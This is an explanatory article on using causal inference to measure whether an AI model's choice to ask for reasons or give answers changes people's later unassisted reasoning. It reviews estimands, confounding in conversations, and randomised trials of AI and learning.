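# Measuring whether an AI assistant's interventions change how people reason later

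## What has to be measured, and why later turns make it hard

People bring AI assistants homework, work problems, medical worries and political arguments, and usually they get an answer. An assistant can also ask what the person already thinks, object to a weak step in their reasoning, or hold the answer back for a while. Teachers do all of this hoping that their pupils will reason better afterwards.

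Whether that hope comes true with an AI assistant is a question for causal inference, the part of statistics that works out what difference an action makes. Each such move by the assistant is an *intervention*. Any effect it has is on what the person writes and decides later, either in the same conversation or days afterwards without an assistant.

### A running example

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her write a letter to the council. She thinks her city should close its centre to cars, because a neighbouring city did so and its shops had a good year. At this turn and every later one, the assistant can either answer (A = 0), which here means drafting the letter, or first ask for reasons (A = 1), for instance why she thinks the closure caused the good year. The *history* is everything the two sides have said before the assistant's next message. The assistant's *conversational policy*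 is its rule for choosing that message based on the history. The rule may be partly random.

Seconds after the assistant replies, a judge (another language model, or a human reader other than the woman) rates how "thought-provoking" the reply is. This rating is S. A week later, the woman takes a test without any assistant. She reads twenty short arguments and marks whether the reasons in each support the conclusion. Her score out of twenty is Y.

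Researchers who build health apps call a result measured soon after an intervention a *proximal outcome*, and the later result that the whole effort aims at a *distal outcome*. *Missing data in microrandomized trials*, a paper on phone prompts for people trying to stop smoking, gives an example of each. The proximal outcome is whether the person used a self-control strategy in the past hour, and the distal outcome is whether they went seven days in a row without smoking by week 12. In the running example, the quality of the woman's next message is a proximal outcome and Y is a distal one. S is neither, since it describes the assistant's text, which she may not have read when the judge scores it.

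### Potential outcomes, randomisation and confounding

Each person would get test score Y(1) if the assistant asks for reasons at a given turn and Y(0) if it answers. Statisticians call these scores *potential outcomes*. The effect of asking on this person is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because the assistant either asks or answers. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In his example, a fourth grader spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one, so the test at the end of the year yields only one of the two scores.

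Holland describes two ways around the problem. One, common in daily life, is to try both actions on the same thing in turn, as when someone flicks a light switch on and off and concludes that the switch works the lamp. This assumes that the timing makes no difference and that the first try has no lasting effect. An intervention meant to improve someone's reasoning violates the second assumption whenever it succeeds. The other way is to estimate the average effect over a population, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], instead of the effect on an individual, where E stands for the average. Some people provide information about the first average and others about the second.

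The comparison then depends on how people end up in the two groups. Suppose that half of a hundred users reason carefully, the other half are in a hurry, and a request for reasons would raise everyone's score by exactly one point. The careful users write longer messages that contain a claim to ask about, so the assistant asks them for reasons more often.

| Users | Number | Y(0), score if it answers | Y(1), score if it asks | How often it asks |
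|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 15 | 16 | 80% |
| Hurried | 50 | 9 | 10 | 20% |

The fifty people who got the question, forty of them careful, scored 14.8 on average. The fifty who got an answer, forty of them hurried, averaged 10.2. An analyst with only the records sees a gap of 4.6 points, but 3.6 of those points come from the different mix of careful and hurried people in the two groups. This is *confounding*, in which some trait of the person influences both what the assistant does and how the person later scores.

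If a coin flip assigns people to groups instead, each group gets about twenty-five people of each kind, the averages are near 13 and 12, and the difference is close to the true value of 1. An analyst who had recorded carefulness could also have estimated this difference without random assignment, by comparing careful people only with each other and doing the same for hurried people. But random assignment also balances, on average, the traits that nobody recorded.

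### Ways to measure a change in reasoning

The twenty-argument test is one of several possible choices for Y. Like most good choices, it is an *unassisted test*, in which the person works alone on problems she has not seen. Such a test can detect both retention and transfer, which Pan and Bjork (2020) distinguish in their work on human learning. Retention means keeping knowledge or skill over weeks, months or years, and transfer means applying it in situations other than those where it was practised.

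Transfer comes in degrees. In *near transfer*, the new problem resembles the old one. For example, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, let people play out a position in Connect Four or Othello with an assistant, then gave them new positions from the same game that relied on the same strategic idea but needed a different first move. *Far transfer* means using a skill in a very different domain. For the letter-writer, near transfer would be spotting the flaw in a claim that a bus lane revived another town's market. Far transfer would be doubting an advertisement in which someone takes a vitamin and gets over a cold. She could do well on the near test having learned only one trick about towns and traffic, while a poor score on the far test may only mean that it was very different from anything in the conversation.

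Accuracy also does not show how a person reached the answer, and short tests give coarse scores. Li and colleagues scored the unaided Connect Four position from 0 to 3. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) used three fraction problems to test what people could do after the assistant was removed. Such scores can be useful when averaged over hundreds of people, but they are too coarse to judge any one person. Perhaps more important, a test that tells people to evaluate arguments measures whether they can, while the letter-writer's trouble may be that she never thinks to do it.

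Liu and colleagues also measured persistence by the share of problems that people skipped. They told participants that wrong answers carried no penalty, so they interpreted a skip as a decision not to try. But pay did not depend on right answers either, so some skips may have been a sensible way to finish sooner. Persistence is also not the same as reasoning well, since a person can persist with a bad argument.

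Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated person says she is 80 per cent sure, she is right roughly 80 per cent of the time. Calibration is useful because someone who knows when she is unsure can check. But a person can be perfectly calibrated without being accurate, for example by guessing on every yes-or-no item and reporting 50 per cent confidence.

Asking people how much they feel they have learned is a much weaker measure. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly allowed or forbade AI tools while 211 undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it. Being allowed to use AI raised scores on an unaided test straight afterwards by 7.2 percentage points, but it did not raise the students' ratings of their own knowledge. The estimated change in those ratings was −0.10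 on a scale from 0 to 10, indistinguishable from zero. Microsoft (2025), in a review of generative AI in education, reports the opposite error, with students overconfident about skills they practised with AI. Because the error can go in either direction, an analyst cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

Researchers can also use a ready-made test of critical thinking, such as the Watson-Glaser appraisal, which employers and education researchers use widely. It has five parts: making inferences, recognising assumptions, drawing deductions, interpreting information and evaluating arguments. A standard test gives different studies a common scale. But this one is so broad that a conversation about one mistaken inference might change the answers to a few items in one part and barely change the total score. People also do better simply because they have seen the items before, so the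 groups being compared need equal exposure to them.

The easiest measure to collect comes from the conversation itself. Human or machine coders mark features of the person's later messages, such as a stated reason or an objection considered. Li and colleagues labelled messages by their function and found that people who thought aloud more with the assistant did better afterwards without it, with a correlation of 0.36. They present this as an association, since people who would have played well anyway may also have more thoughts to voice. In the running example, the assistant asks the person for reasons, so her reply will contain them and the count will go up whether or not her thinking has changed. Reasons she volunteers several turns later, when the assistant has stopped asking, are better evidence of a change.

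### Performance during practice and learning that lasts

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. In *Learning Versus Performance*, a review of several decades of experiments, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define performance as the temporary fluctuations in behaviour or knowledge observable during or right after practice, and learning as the relatively permanent change that supports retention and transfer. They describe cases in which one changes without the other, and cases in which the same method improves one but worsens the other.

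Learning may not show in behavior until later. In a 1930 experiment by Tolman and Honzik, rats that explored a maze for ten days without finding food made as many errors as rats that never got any. Once food appeared on day 11, their errors dropped to about the level of rats that had found food there from the start. Similarly, an unimpressive next message from the letter-writer does not rule out an effect.

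Early measurements are hard to rely on because the group that does better at first sometimes does worse later. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1968 study by Baker in which people learned to track a target with a joystick, some with another person physically guiding them. The guided group did better in training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group retained no more than people who had only watched. In a study by Rohrer and Taylor, people practised finding the volumes of four kinds of solid. Those who did all the problems of one kind together solved more during practice than those who worked through the kinds in mixed order, but fewer a week later.

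The work on recall is the closest to the running example. Roediger and Karpicke had people read a prose passage and then either reread it or try to recall it, with no feedback. Five minutes later, the rereaders remembered more. After two days, and again after a week, those who had tried to recall it remembered more, although they had recalled only about 70 per cent of the passage and the rereaders had seen all of it twice. An assistant that asks for reasons also makes people produce something they could otherwise have read. But recalling a passage is very different from judging an argument, and most of the experiments in the review concern movements and memory. They show that a measurement taken too early can have the wrong sign, but not that it will have the wrong sign here. Still, designers who tuned an assistant to improve the very next message would have no protection against building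 one that, like a hand on the joystick, helps at first and does harm later.

### Why a score earned with the assistant present is ambiguous

A language model can do the whole task for a learner, whereas the person who guided the joystick left the learner's hand on it. In its discussion of learning theory, *Generativism* (2026) argues that when a learner can delegate an essay or an analysis to a machine, the finished work no longer shows whether any learning took place.

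In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, graders who did not know which students had been allowed to use AI rated that group's first essays 0.34 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures the usual spread of scores, here among students without AI). The share of the group's text that a detector flagged as machine-written was also 22.2 percentage points higher. The better essays could have come from the AI's sentences, the students' learning, or both, and reading them more closely could not have shown which. A second essay, which everyone wrote a week later without AI, helped to separate these explanations. The essays from the group previously allowed AI were still 0.24 standard deviations better, but they no longer contained more text flagged as machine-written. However, the 9 per cent of AI users who mostly had the AI write for them had also handed in higher-rated first essays,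 and their second essays showed no advantage. These students chose to work that way, so the comparison is not randomised, but it shows that similar early scores can precede different later ones.

A smaller study shows how much an assistant's answer can affect a test score. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 working adults fifteen modified Watson-Glaser items, each with an answer and explanation from a language model, and asked whether the model was correct. The researchers had planted a wrong conclusion in seven of the fifteen. Depending on the length of the explanation, participants had an estimated 71 to 81 per cent chance of judging correctly when the model was right, and 25 to 54 per cent when it was wrong. These estimates are imprecise because the sample was so small. But a participant who agreed with everything would have scored eight out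 of fifteen without reasoning, and more if the researchers had planted fewer errors.

The same ambiguity affects much-cited research on ChatGPT in education. Deng and colleagues (2025) pooled experiments and reported an average benefit of 0.70 standard deviations. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, object that this probably reflects performance on the immediate task, and they call for tests of retention and transfer. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, coded 63 comparisons from the pooled studies. Fourteen had no direct measure of learning, one did not give enough information to tell, and in seven the ChatGPT group used ChatGPT during the final test, which leaves 41. Even that number may be too high. *The Wrong Test* (2026), a blog post on the same dispute, reports that Deng and colleagues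 found that 33 of the 51 studies behind their performance estimate did not say whether students could use ChatGPT in the test, and only nine clearly prohibited it.

Differences in scores on unaided tests can also come from unequal teaching, practice or time. Of the 41 comparisons, 27 favoured ChatGPT, but Lawson and colleagues could confirm in only one of those 27 that these were comparable between the two groups. For most of the others, the published reports gave too little detail to judge.

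### What any method has to cope with

A study of the letter-writer and people like her therefore has to measure their reasoning later, without the assistant, which creates other problems. The assistant makes ten choices in a ten-turn conversation, but the study measures only one Y a week later, and that result can't be traced to a particular turn. In the meantime she reads the news, argues with friends and probably opens another chatbot. Randomisation spreads such events over both groups, so they don't bias the comparison, but they add noise that can hide a small effect. Some people also don't come back. If they are mainly people who were annoyed by the assistant's questions, the remaining scores in the group that got questions come from people who liked them.

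The turns also depend on one another. When the assistant asks for reasons at turn one, the woman's second message changes, and so does whatever the assistant does next. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, illustrate this with two people randomly assigned to the same rude chatbot. One is a therapist, who soon steers the exchange back to civility, and the other is an internet troll, who replies with an insult and gets a worse one back. Their conversations differ because of who they are, so comparing people by how much rudeness they met would bring confounding back into a randomised study. Comparing people by how often the assistant asked them for reasons would do the same, if the assistant asks more when the person writes thoughtfully. Holding the later turns fixed does not solve this, because the first question may work by improving the second message.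 There are also too many possible sequences to compare each one directly. Two options at each of ten turns give 1,024 sequences, so most studies would have few people, or none, for any particular one.

Measuring outcomes well is also expensive. Contractor and Reyes paid students $5 for attending one session and $50 for attending both, put two proctors in each room, and recruited 309 graders with postgraduate degrees for the essays. Nearly all the students (97 per cent) returned for the second session. Even so, the gain on the test a week later, 0.21 standard deviations, fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068).

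Most effects in education are smaller than that. Contractor and Reyes cite a survey of 747 randomised trials with a median effect of 0.10 standard deviations. By the standard formula, a trial with two equal groups needs about 15.7/d² people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size d. For d = 0.10 that is roughly 1,570 per group, or 3,140 in all, and at $50 a person attendance alone would cost about $157,000. Those 747 trials mostly tested whole programmes of teaching. One question at one turn of one conversation may well have a smaller effect, and halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

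## Which effect of a conversation is being estimated

Researchers have to decide which effect they want to estimate before they choose a sample size. "Asking for reasons helps" may mean that people do better with an assistant that tends to ask, that one question at turn three helped, or that each further question adds something. These claims need different comparisons, and randomizing participants once at the start of the study supports only the first. Fresh and Shin, of Duke University, distinguish the possible effects in experiments where people talk with a chatbot. Their examples come from politics, but most of the framework applies to other subjects.

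### A conversation in symbols

Let Rₜ be the letter-writer's message at turn t and Mₜ the assistant's reply. The history before that reply is Hₜ, so H₂ = (R₁, M₁, R₂). The policy π gives the probability π(m | h) that the assistant sends message m after history h. The realised conversation over T turns is C = (R₁, M₁, …, R_T, M_T).

In the running example, A is a feature of Mₜ that equals 1 for asking and 0 for answering. Z is the version of the assistant that the study assigns to a person, and U is whatever she brings with her, such as patience or a taste for argument. The experimenter controls Z, and through it π, but C depends on both π and U.

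### What each effect means and what it assumes

Statisticians call an effect *identified* if the study would reveal its true value given enough participants. The table gives Fresh and Shin's main estimands, restated in terms of the letter-writer.

| Effect | Question it answers | What identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment, E[Y(z) − Y(z′)] | Do people score higher if the study gives them assistant z instead of z′? | Random assignment, with no participant affecting another |
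| Opening message, E[Y(m₁) − Y(m₁′)] | Does it matter whether the first reply asks for reasons or drafts the letter? | Random choice of the first reply |
| Policy, E[Y(π) − Y(π′)] | What happens if a company deploys rule π instead of π′? | Random assignment to rules that stay fixed during the study |
| Message given history, E[Y(h, m) − Y(h, m′)] | After this exact exchange, would a question have done more than a draft? | Among people with the same history, a message that is as good as random, with some chance of each |
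| Feature, E[Y(d) − Y(d′)] | Does being a question matter, apart from length and tone? | As for a message, and no other influential feature may vary along with this one |
| Cumulative exposure, E[Y(e) − Y(e′)] | What do four questions do that one does not? | As for a feature, at every turn |

The effect of assignment and the effect of the policy are the same in a simple trial, but they differ when Z changes several things at once, such as the model's instructions, the greeting and the name on the screen. Estimating the policy effect also requires the rule to stay the same throughout the study. If the company updates the model halfway through, or the assistant learns from one participant which arguments work and uses them on the next, the study has no single policy to evaluate.

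Fresh and Shin mostly analyse chatbots that speak first. People who use an assistant usually write first, so even the assistant's first reply has a conversation history behind it. Choosing the reply at random, regardless of what the person wrote, still makes the comparison fair.

The effect of a message given a history also depends on the assistant's policy for the rest of the conversation. If the assistant asks for reasons at turn three, the question may do more if the assistant follows it up than if it drops it. Trials that randomise single messages make this dependence explicit by estimating what statisticians call an excursion effect. The same message can also mean different things after different histories. "Why do you think so?" can sound interested in a friendly exchange and obstructive after the assistant has twice refused to draft a letter. Estimating the effect for one exact history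 avoids this problem, but averaging over histories mixes the two cases.

Another possible target is the effect of the whole realised conversation, E[Y(c) − Y(c′)], which is the average difference in later reasoning between having conversation c and having conversation c′. Estimating it would require conversations to be as good as randomly assigned, which a study can't arrange while people are free to write what they like.

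### Why a randomised study can still have confounded conversations

In the imagined study, the therapist and the internet troll were randomly assigned the same rude chatbot, and the outcome is what people think of democratic institutions. The two may well have differed on that before either typed a word. Random assignment makes Z independent of U, but it doesn't make C independent of U, because participants help write C after they are assigned a chatbot.

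Researchers can directly test one link in this chain, whether a person's wording changes the assistant's next move. Li and colleagues took conversations from their board-game experiment and rewrote single messages by participants, keeping the earlier conversation, board position and model the same. They then checked whether the assistant's next turn contained a particular kind of move. The rewriting had an effect in all four models they tried, from three providers, although the size of the effect depended on how often a model made that move anyway.

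Regressing test scores on the number of questions the assistant asks can show a large effect where none exists. Suppose the assistant's questions have no effect on scores on a 100-point test. Half the users are careful and score 80. Their messages contain many claims to probe, so the assistant asks each of them four questions. The other half are hurried and score 60, and the assistant asks each of them one question. The regression gives a slope of (80 − 60)/(4 − 1), or about 6.7 points per question.

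Suppose these people were one arm of a randomised trial, and a second arm with the same mix of users had an assistant that never asks questions. Both arms average 70, so the estimated effect of assignment is zero, which is correct. But if the analyst pools the arms and regresses scores on the number of questions, the estimated effect is still 2.8 points per question. Within the questioning arm, comparing careful users only with other careful users would not fix this, because they all got four questions and there is no data on how a careful user does after one.

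Fresh and Shin argue that confounding can remain even among people with identical histories, because the message a person receives may still carry information about her. This seems too pessimistic for an assistant that reacts only to the text. By their own definition, its policy depends only on the history, so two people with the same transcript have the same chance of getting a question. The worry is justified if the assistant also uses something the analyst lacks, such as saved notes from earlier chats, or if the analyst replaces the transcript with a summary. With complete records, the bigger obstacle is that hardly any two people share a transcript beyond the first turn or so. One way to try to get around this is to reweight logged conversations by the assistant's probabilities.

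### A message is a bundle of features

Suppose a coin flip at turn three decides whether the assistant asks the woman why she thinks the closure caused the good year or gives her a finished letter. The comparison between those two replies is fair, but the question is also shorter and more personal than the letter, mentions her weakest claim, and leaves her without the letter she came for. Any of these differences could change her test score a week later.

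Political scientists have faced this problem with leaflets and speeches. In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) call the rule that sorts texts into categories a codebook function. Here the function would label each message as a question or an answer. To treat the label as the cause, a researcher has to assume that texts with the same label would get the same average response. In their example, two candidate biographies both mention military service, but one adds a dishonourable discharge. An assistant could likewise ask "What makes you think so?" or "Why on earth would you think that?", and this codebook would give both the same label.

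Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, show when randomising whole texts is enough to identify the effect of one feature. The other features must either be unrelated to it across the texts or have no effect on the outcome. In one invented example, negative campaign advertisements lower turnout by 8 percentage points on average, but they also differ from other advertisements in how often they focus on policy, which affects turnout too. Comparing people who saw negative advertisements with people who saw others gives a drop of 10.7 points, even though the advertisements were randomly assigned. Fong and Grimmer also reviewed 51 articles with text treatments from two leading political science journals. Of the 29 survey experiments, 97 per cent used only one text per condition, and in 66 per cent some other feature could have explained the result.

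Researchers cannot literally hold everything else about a text fixed while varying one feature. Ben-Michael and Branson (2026), in *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments*, point out that any given text either has the feature or lacks it, so nobody can read the same text with and without it. Researchers can only match texts on a list of other features. A short list leaves out features that matter, while a complete one would describe each text so fully that no text with the feature would match one without it.

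Researchers should not use matching to remove differences that the treatment necessarily creates, because those differences are part of the treatment. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, require researchers to say which aspects of a text the intervention changes and which stay fixed. If a user asks for a letter and the intervention is to ask a question instead of answering, the absence of the letter is part of the intervention. To estimate the effect of the question itself, researchers need a third version in which the assistant drafts the letter and also asks the question.

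Fong and Grimmer recommend using many versions of each text. In a survey experiment on the Hong Kong protests, run in 2019 and again in 2020 with about 2,000 people each time, they wrote 100 versions of an argument about past American commitments to Hong Kong, which combined with other arguments to make 555,660 possible texts. The commitment argument raised support for helping the protesters by 5.2 points on a 100-point scale in the first survey and 2.7 in the second. A critic might object that these texts also mentioned dates from the 1980s and 1990s more often, which could have made the commitment seem weightier. Because the texts varied, Fong and Grimmer could code the dates afterwards and adjust for them, which changed the estimates to 4.7 and 2.5 points. With one text per condition, they would have needed a new experiment to do this.

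Language models can easily write a hundred versions of a question, but Imai and Nakamura (2026) warn in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* that this doesn't remove the confounding. A model has learned which ideas go together in real writing, so it may change several when told to change one. Their remedy is to estimate and adjust for the other features using the numbers inside the model that represent each text. This requires a model whose internals are open to the researcher, and it assumes that the feature of interest can change while the others stay the same. Ben-Michael and Branson don't need the internals. They choose which generated texts to show so that those with and without the feature resemble each other, but closely matched texts may be unlike what an assistant would normally write.

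An intervention's effect also depends on its position. Nakamura and Imai reanalysed the Hong Kong data for 2,085 people who had read two-sentence texts. The commitment argument shifted opinion noticeably when it came in the first sentence and much less when it came in the second. If moving an argument by one sentence can change its effect that much, there is little reason to expect a question to have the same effect at every turn of a ten-turn conversation. Those readers also could not reply, whereas in a conversation with an assistant, the first seven turns have already changed the person who is asked a question at turn eight.

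### Designs that get closer to a single move

Fresh and Shin propose several ways to learn about messages and features without assigning whole conversations. The most direct is to randomise the message. At chosen turns, the experimenter looks at the history and draws the assistant's next message with known probabilities, which breaks the link between the person's traits and that message. The result applies only to the kinds of moments the experimenter chose, such as turns where the user has just claimed that one thing caused another. It is also still an effect of messages, so the bundling problem remains unless the messages come in many versions.

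Since full histories almost never repeat, the analyst can group them by a summary φ(H), such as whether the user has given any reason so far. If the assistant chose the message by its ordinary policy, the summary must capture everything in the history that influenced both that choice and the later score, or the estimate may be biased. If the message was chosen at random with the same odds at every turn, even a crude summary avoids this bias, and the groups show where questions work better. Broader groups contain more people but combine more varied situations.

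An average effect measured in one group of users generalizes poorly to other groups, even when questions work the same way in all of them. Suppose a question from the assistant adds 3 points when the user has already given a reason and nothing otherwise. If users have already given a reason at 60 per cent of eligible turns, the average effect is 1.8 points. If they have done so at only 20 per cent, it is 0.6 points.

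Another option is to give the assistant a policy that users can barely influence, such as asking three questions whatever happens. This weakens the link between careful users and frequent questions. In the extreme case, it leaves no variation within an arm, and the study can again only compare policies. The researcher can also restrict both the user and the assistant to a menu of prepared messages, so that the same histories recur. Fresh and Shin worry that this gives up the freedom that makes something a conversation. The loss seems especially serious in a study of reasoning, because picking a reason from a menu is much easier than thinking of one.

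The last proposal uses assignment as an *instrument*, a randomized variable that changes the number of questions people get. The analyst divides the effect of assignment on scores by its effect on the number of questions. In the trial above, the questioning assistant asks 2.5 questions on average and the other asks none, so the estimate is 0/2.5 = 0 points per question, which is right. But this works only if assignment affects scores through questions alone. If the questioning assistant also writes shorter replies, which people read more carefully, and this adds 2 points, the estimate becomes 2/2.5 = 0.8 points per question, even though the questions still have no effect. The method also assumes that being assigned the questioning assistant never reduces the number of questions a person gets. The estimate applies only to people whose conversations the assignment changed.

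### Whether the policy effect is enough

A researcher might therefore reasonably settle for the effect of assignment or policy. Random assignment identifies it without any theory of what a question is. A developer choosing between two assistants also needs this effect, because it includes users who avoid the questions and, if the study follows them up, those who give up and leave. Egami and colleagues note that companies often compare blocks of text this way without trying to find out why one does better.

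Fresh and Shin would not stop there, because researchers usually want to know how an effect comes about. Stopping there can also lead a developer to drop a policy that would help some users. Suppose asking everyone for reasons raises careful users' scores by 4 points and lowers hurried users' scores by 4. With equal numbers of each, the average effect is zero, so the developer drops the policy. Asking only the careful users would have raised the overall average by 2. This problem is fairly easy to fix if the study measured carefulness before assignment. The analyst can then compare the arms separately within each group, and randomisation still guards against confounding.

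It is harder to know whether an effect will persist when the model changes. A policy effect is specific to one combination of model and instructions, and the next model may ask its questions in a different tone or at greater length. Knowing which part of the combination helped would give the developer some basis for predicting the effect of the next one.

One compromise is to randomise people among several policies that differ in one instruction each. *Just the facts* did this with conversations in which GPT-4 tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs, assigning 1,297 participants to eight versions. Most versions still reduced belief. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, attributes the reduction mainly to the factual content of the replies. Randomising the instructions gives better evidence about which feature of the replies reduces belief than any regression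 on transcripts, though an instruction to leave out facts may also change the length and confidence of the replies.

It also takes a lot of people. Eight equal groups would have had about 162 people each, enough by the formula in the previous section to detect a difference of roughly 0.31 standard deviations between two groups. Detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations with the same eight versions would take about 12,560 people in total.

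## Trials that assign people to different assistants

Researchers can estimate the effect of a whole conversational policy by giving different people different assistants, then testing everyone without an assistant. Much of the randomised evidence on AI and learning comes from such trials.

### How the design works

A trial with people like the letter-writer would begin with a pretest in which everyone judges short arguments alone. A computer then randomly assigns each person to an assistant that asks for reasons, an assistant that drafts whatever people request, or no assistant. Everyone works on the same tasks for the same length of time. The researchers then test everyone on new arguments without an assistant. Ideally, they test everyone again a week or more later, because the early and late results can show opposite effects.

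Adjusting for pretest scores lets the trial use fewer people. If pretest and final scores correlate at 0.7, the adjustment removes about half the variance in final scores (0.7² = 0.49), so the trial needs about half as many people. Researchers can also use the pretest to screen out people who can't do the task, as long as everyone takes it before using an assistant.

Without the group that has no assistant, the trial could show that one assistant is better than the other, but not whether both leave people worse off than practising alone. People who have just lost an assistant may also score lower because they are annoyed or distracted, so a careful design takes something away from the control group too.

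### Losses after an assistant that gives answers

Liu and colleagues ran three such trials with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. In the first, 354 people worked through fifteen fraction problems in about thirteen minutes. For the first twelve problems, 191 people had access to GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The other 163 worked alone. In both groups, anyone who submitted a wrong answer saw the correct solution. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems unaided. The group that had started with GPT-5 solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the control group solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per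 cent.

This comparison is seriously flawed because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed people who couldn't do fractions from the control group, but similar people in the AI group could copy the answers and stay in. The analysis kept 185 of the 191 people with AI but only 120 of the 163 without it. If all the excluded people would have failed every test problem, the solve rate among everyone assigned would have been about 55 per cent in both groups. That assumption is extreme, but the calculation shows that the exclusions alone could have produced the whole gap.

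The second trial, with 667 people, fixed this with a pretest. Everyone first did three easy problems alone, and the researchers excluded people who solved none of them or failed the attention check. This removed 12 per cent of the AI group and 13 per cent of the control group. The control group also got a sidebar with worked solutions to the pretest, and the sidebar disappeared when the AI did. This time the AI group solved 71 per cent of the test problems and the control group 77 per cent (p = 0.019). The gap shrank from 0.45 standard deviations to 0.20, which suggests that the first trial's exclusions had inflated its result, although the sidebar and some of the problems also changed. The AI group skipped 10 per cent of the problems and the control group 7 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The evidence for lower scores is therefore stronger than the evidence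 for lower persistence, at least with fractions.

The third trial used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each question presents two short texts and asks, for example, how the author of one would respond to the argument in the other. This is much closer to the letter-writer's task than fractions are. People answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three more alone. On those three, the group that had had GPT-5 got 76 per cent right and the other group got 89 per cent. The GPT-5 group also skipped more often, 8 per cent against 1 per cent, where an answer in under five seconds counted as a skip. The trial was small, with 168 people in the analysis, but the gap in correct answers remained when the researchers dropped the two lowest scorers from the GPT-5 group.

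After the second trial, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61 per cent who had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the test problems. The 27 per cent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. The remaining 12 per cent said they had not used it, and they solved 89 per cent, far more than the control group. Since they took no help from the AI, they were probably better at fractions to begin with, and the pretest was too easy to show it. People chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may also have started out better than those who asked for answers. Their higher score is therefore not clear evidence for an assistant that gives hints.

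Bastani, Bastani and colleagues had already found a similar loss in schools with an older model, GPT-4 from 2023, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). According to Knowledge at Wharton, nearly 1,000 high-school maths students in Turkey took part. One group practised with an ordinary chat interface, another with a guarded tutor that used teachers' input and gave hints rather than answers, and a control group with only its usual resources, such as the textbook. Students with the ordinary interface scored 48 per cent higher than the control group during practice, but 17 per cent lower on an exam taken without it. Contractor and Reyes convert the exam loss to 0.19 standard deviations, very close to the loss Liu and colleagues found in their second trial.

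The guarded tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent, but its users did about as well in the exam as students who had never had AI. Because assignment to the assistants was random, this is better evidence than the comparison between people who sought answers and those who sought hints. It shows that an assistant's design can largely prevent the harm, but not that withholding answers is what prevented it, because the guarded tutor also had the teachers' input.

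### A gain that lasted a week

Contractor and Reyes found that AI access improved students' test scores. Their students, at Middlebury College in the United States, had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a first essay. The computer rooms that allowed AI provided a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. In the July 2026 version of the paper, students with AI access scored 0.27 standard deviations (6.7 percentage points) higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, and 0.27 standard deviations (5.1 percentage points) higher on new questions a week later.

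The later result's statistical significance depends on details of the analysis, with a p-value of 0.027 in this version but 0.068 in another. On the earlier test, students in the AI rooms were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules, for example by looking things up. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this cheating accounts for at most about a third of the immediate gain. It could not explain a gain a week later unless the same students cheated again.

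These figures compare everyone who was allowed to use AI with everyone who was not, and only about two-thirds of those allowed to use it did. If permission alone made no difference to those who didn't use it, the immediate effect on those who did was about 0.40 standard deviations. A college deciding whether to allow AI needs the smaller effect, averaged over everyone allowed to use it, because it can't make students use it.

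### Why the trials disagree

Contractor and Reyes found a gain where Liu and colleagues found a loss. The timing of the tests can't explain this difference, because the gain already appeared on the immediate test, though the loss might have faded within a week. Differences between the models are not a good explanation either, because the losses came with GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the gain came with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released between them.

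The difference in tasks is a more plausible explanation. People get better at fractions by working through problems, so an assistant that supplies the answer takes away the practice. The Middlebury students had to take in unfamiliar facts and ideas, and a good explanation can help with that. With AI, they spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. Their total time stayed about the same, partly because students who finished early had to wait in the laboratory anyway. Contractor and Reyes caution that they measured learning per unit of time, and that many students use AI to save time. A student who learns slightly more per minute but stops after ten minutes may well learn less overall.

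People also used the assistants differently. Contractor and Reyes used a language model to classify the students' chat logs. It classed 49 per cent of the AI users as working with the AI, for example by asking for explanations, and 32 per cent as having the AI do the work. (The other version of the paper put only 9 per cent in a similar category, so the two uses are evidently hard to separate.) A week later, the estimated gain on the test was 0.29 standard deviations for those who worked with the AI and 0.19 for those who had it do the work. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, and again the students themselves chose how to use the AI.

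Incentives may have affected how people used the AI. The Middlebury students had a reason to learn because each correct test answer earned them a ticket in a cash lottery, whereas Liu and colleagues paid everyone the same regardless of their answers. The Middlebury students were also strong academically, with an average grade of 3.68 out of 4, and those in the bottom quarter by grades or entrance-test scores gained almost nothing. This might help explain why school pupils and online workers did worse, although each quarter contains only about fifty students.

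Contractor and Reyes also collected 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. Learning improved by an average of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often came from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains from designs that used it as a coach. This pattern fits the explanations above, but the experiments differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

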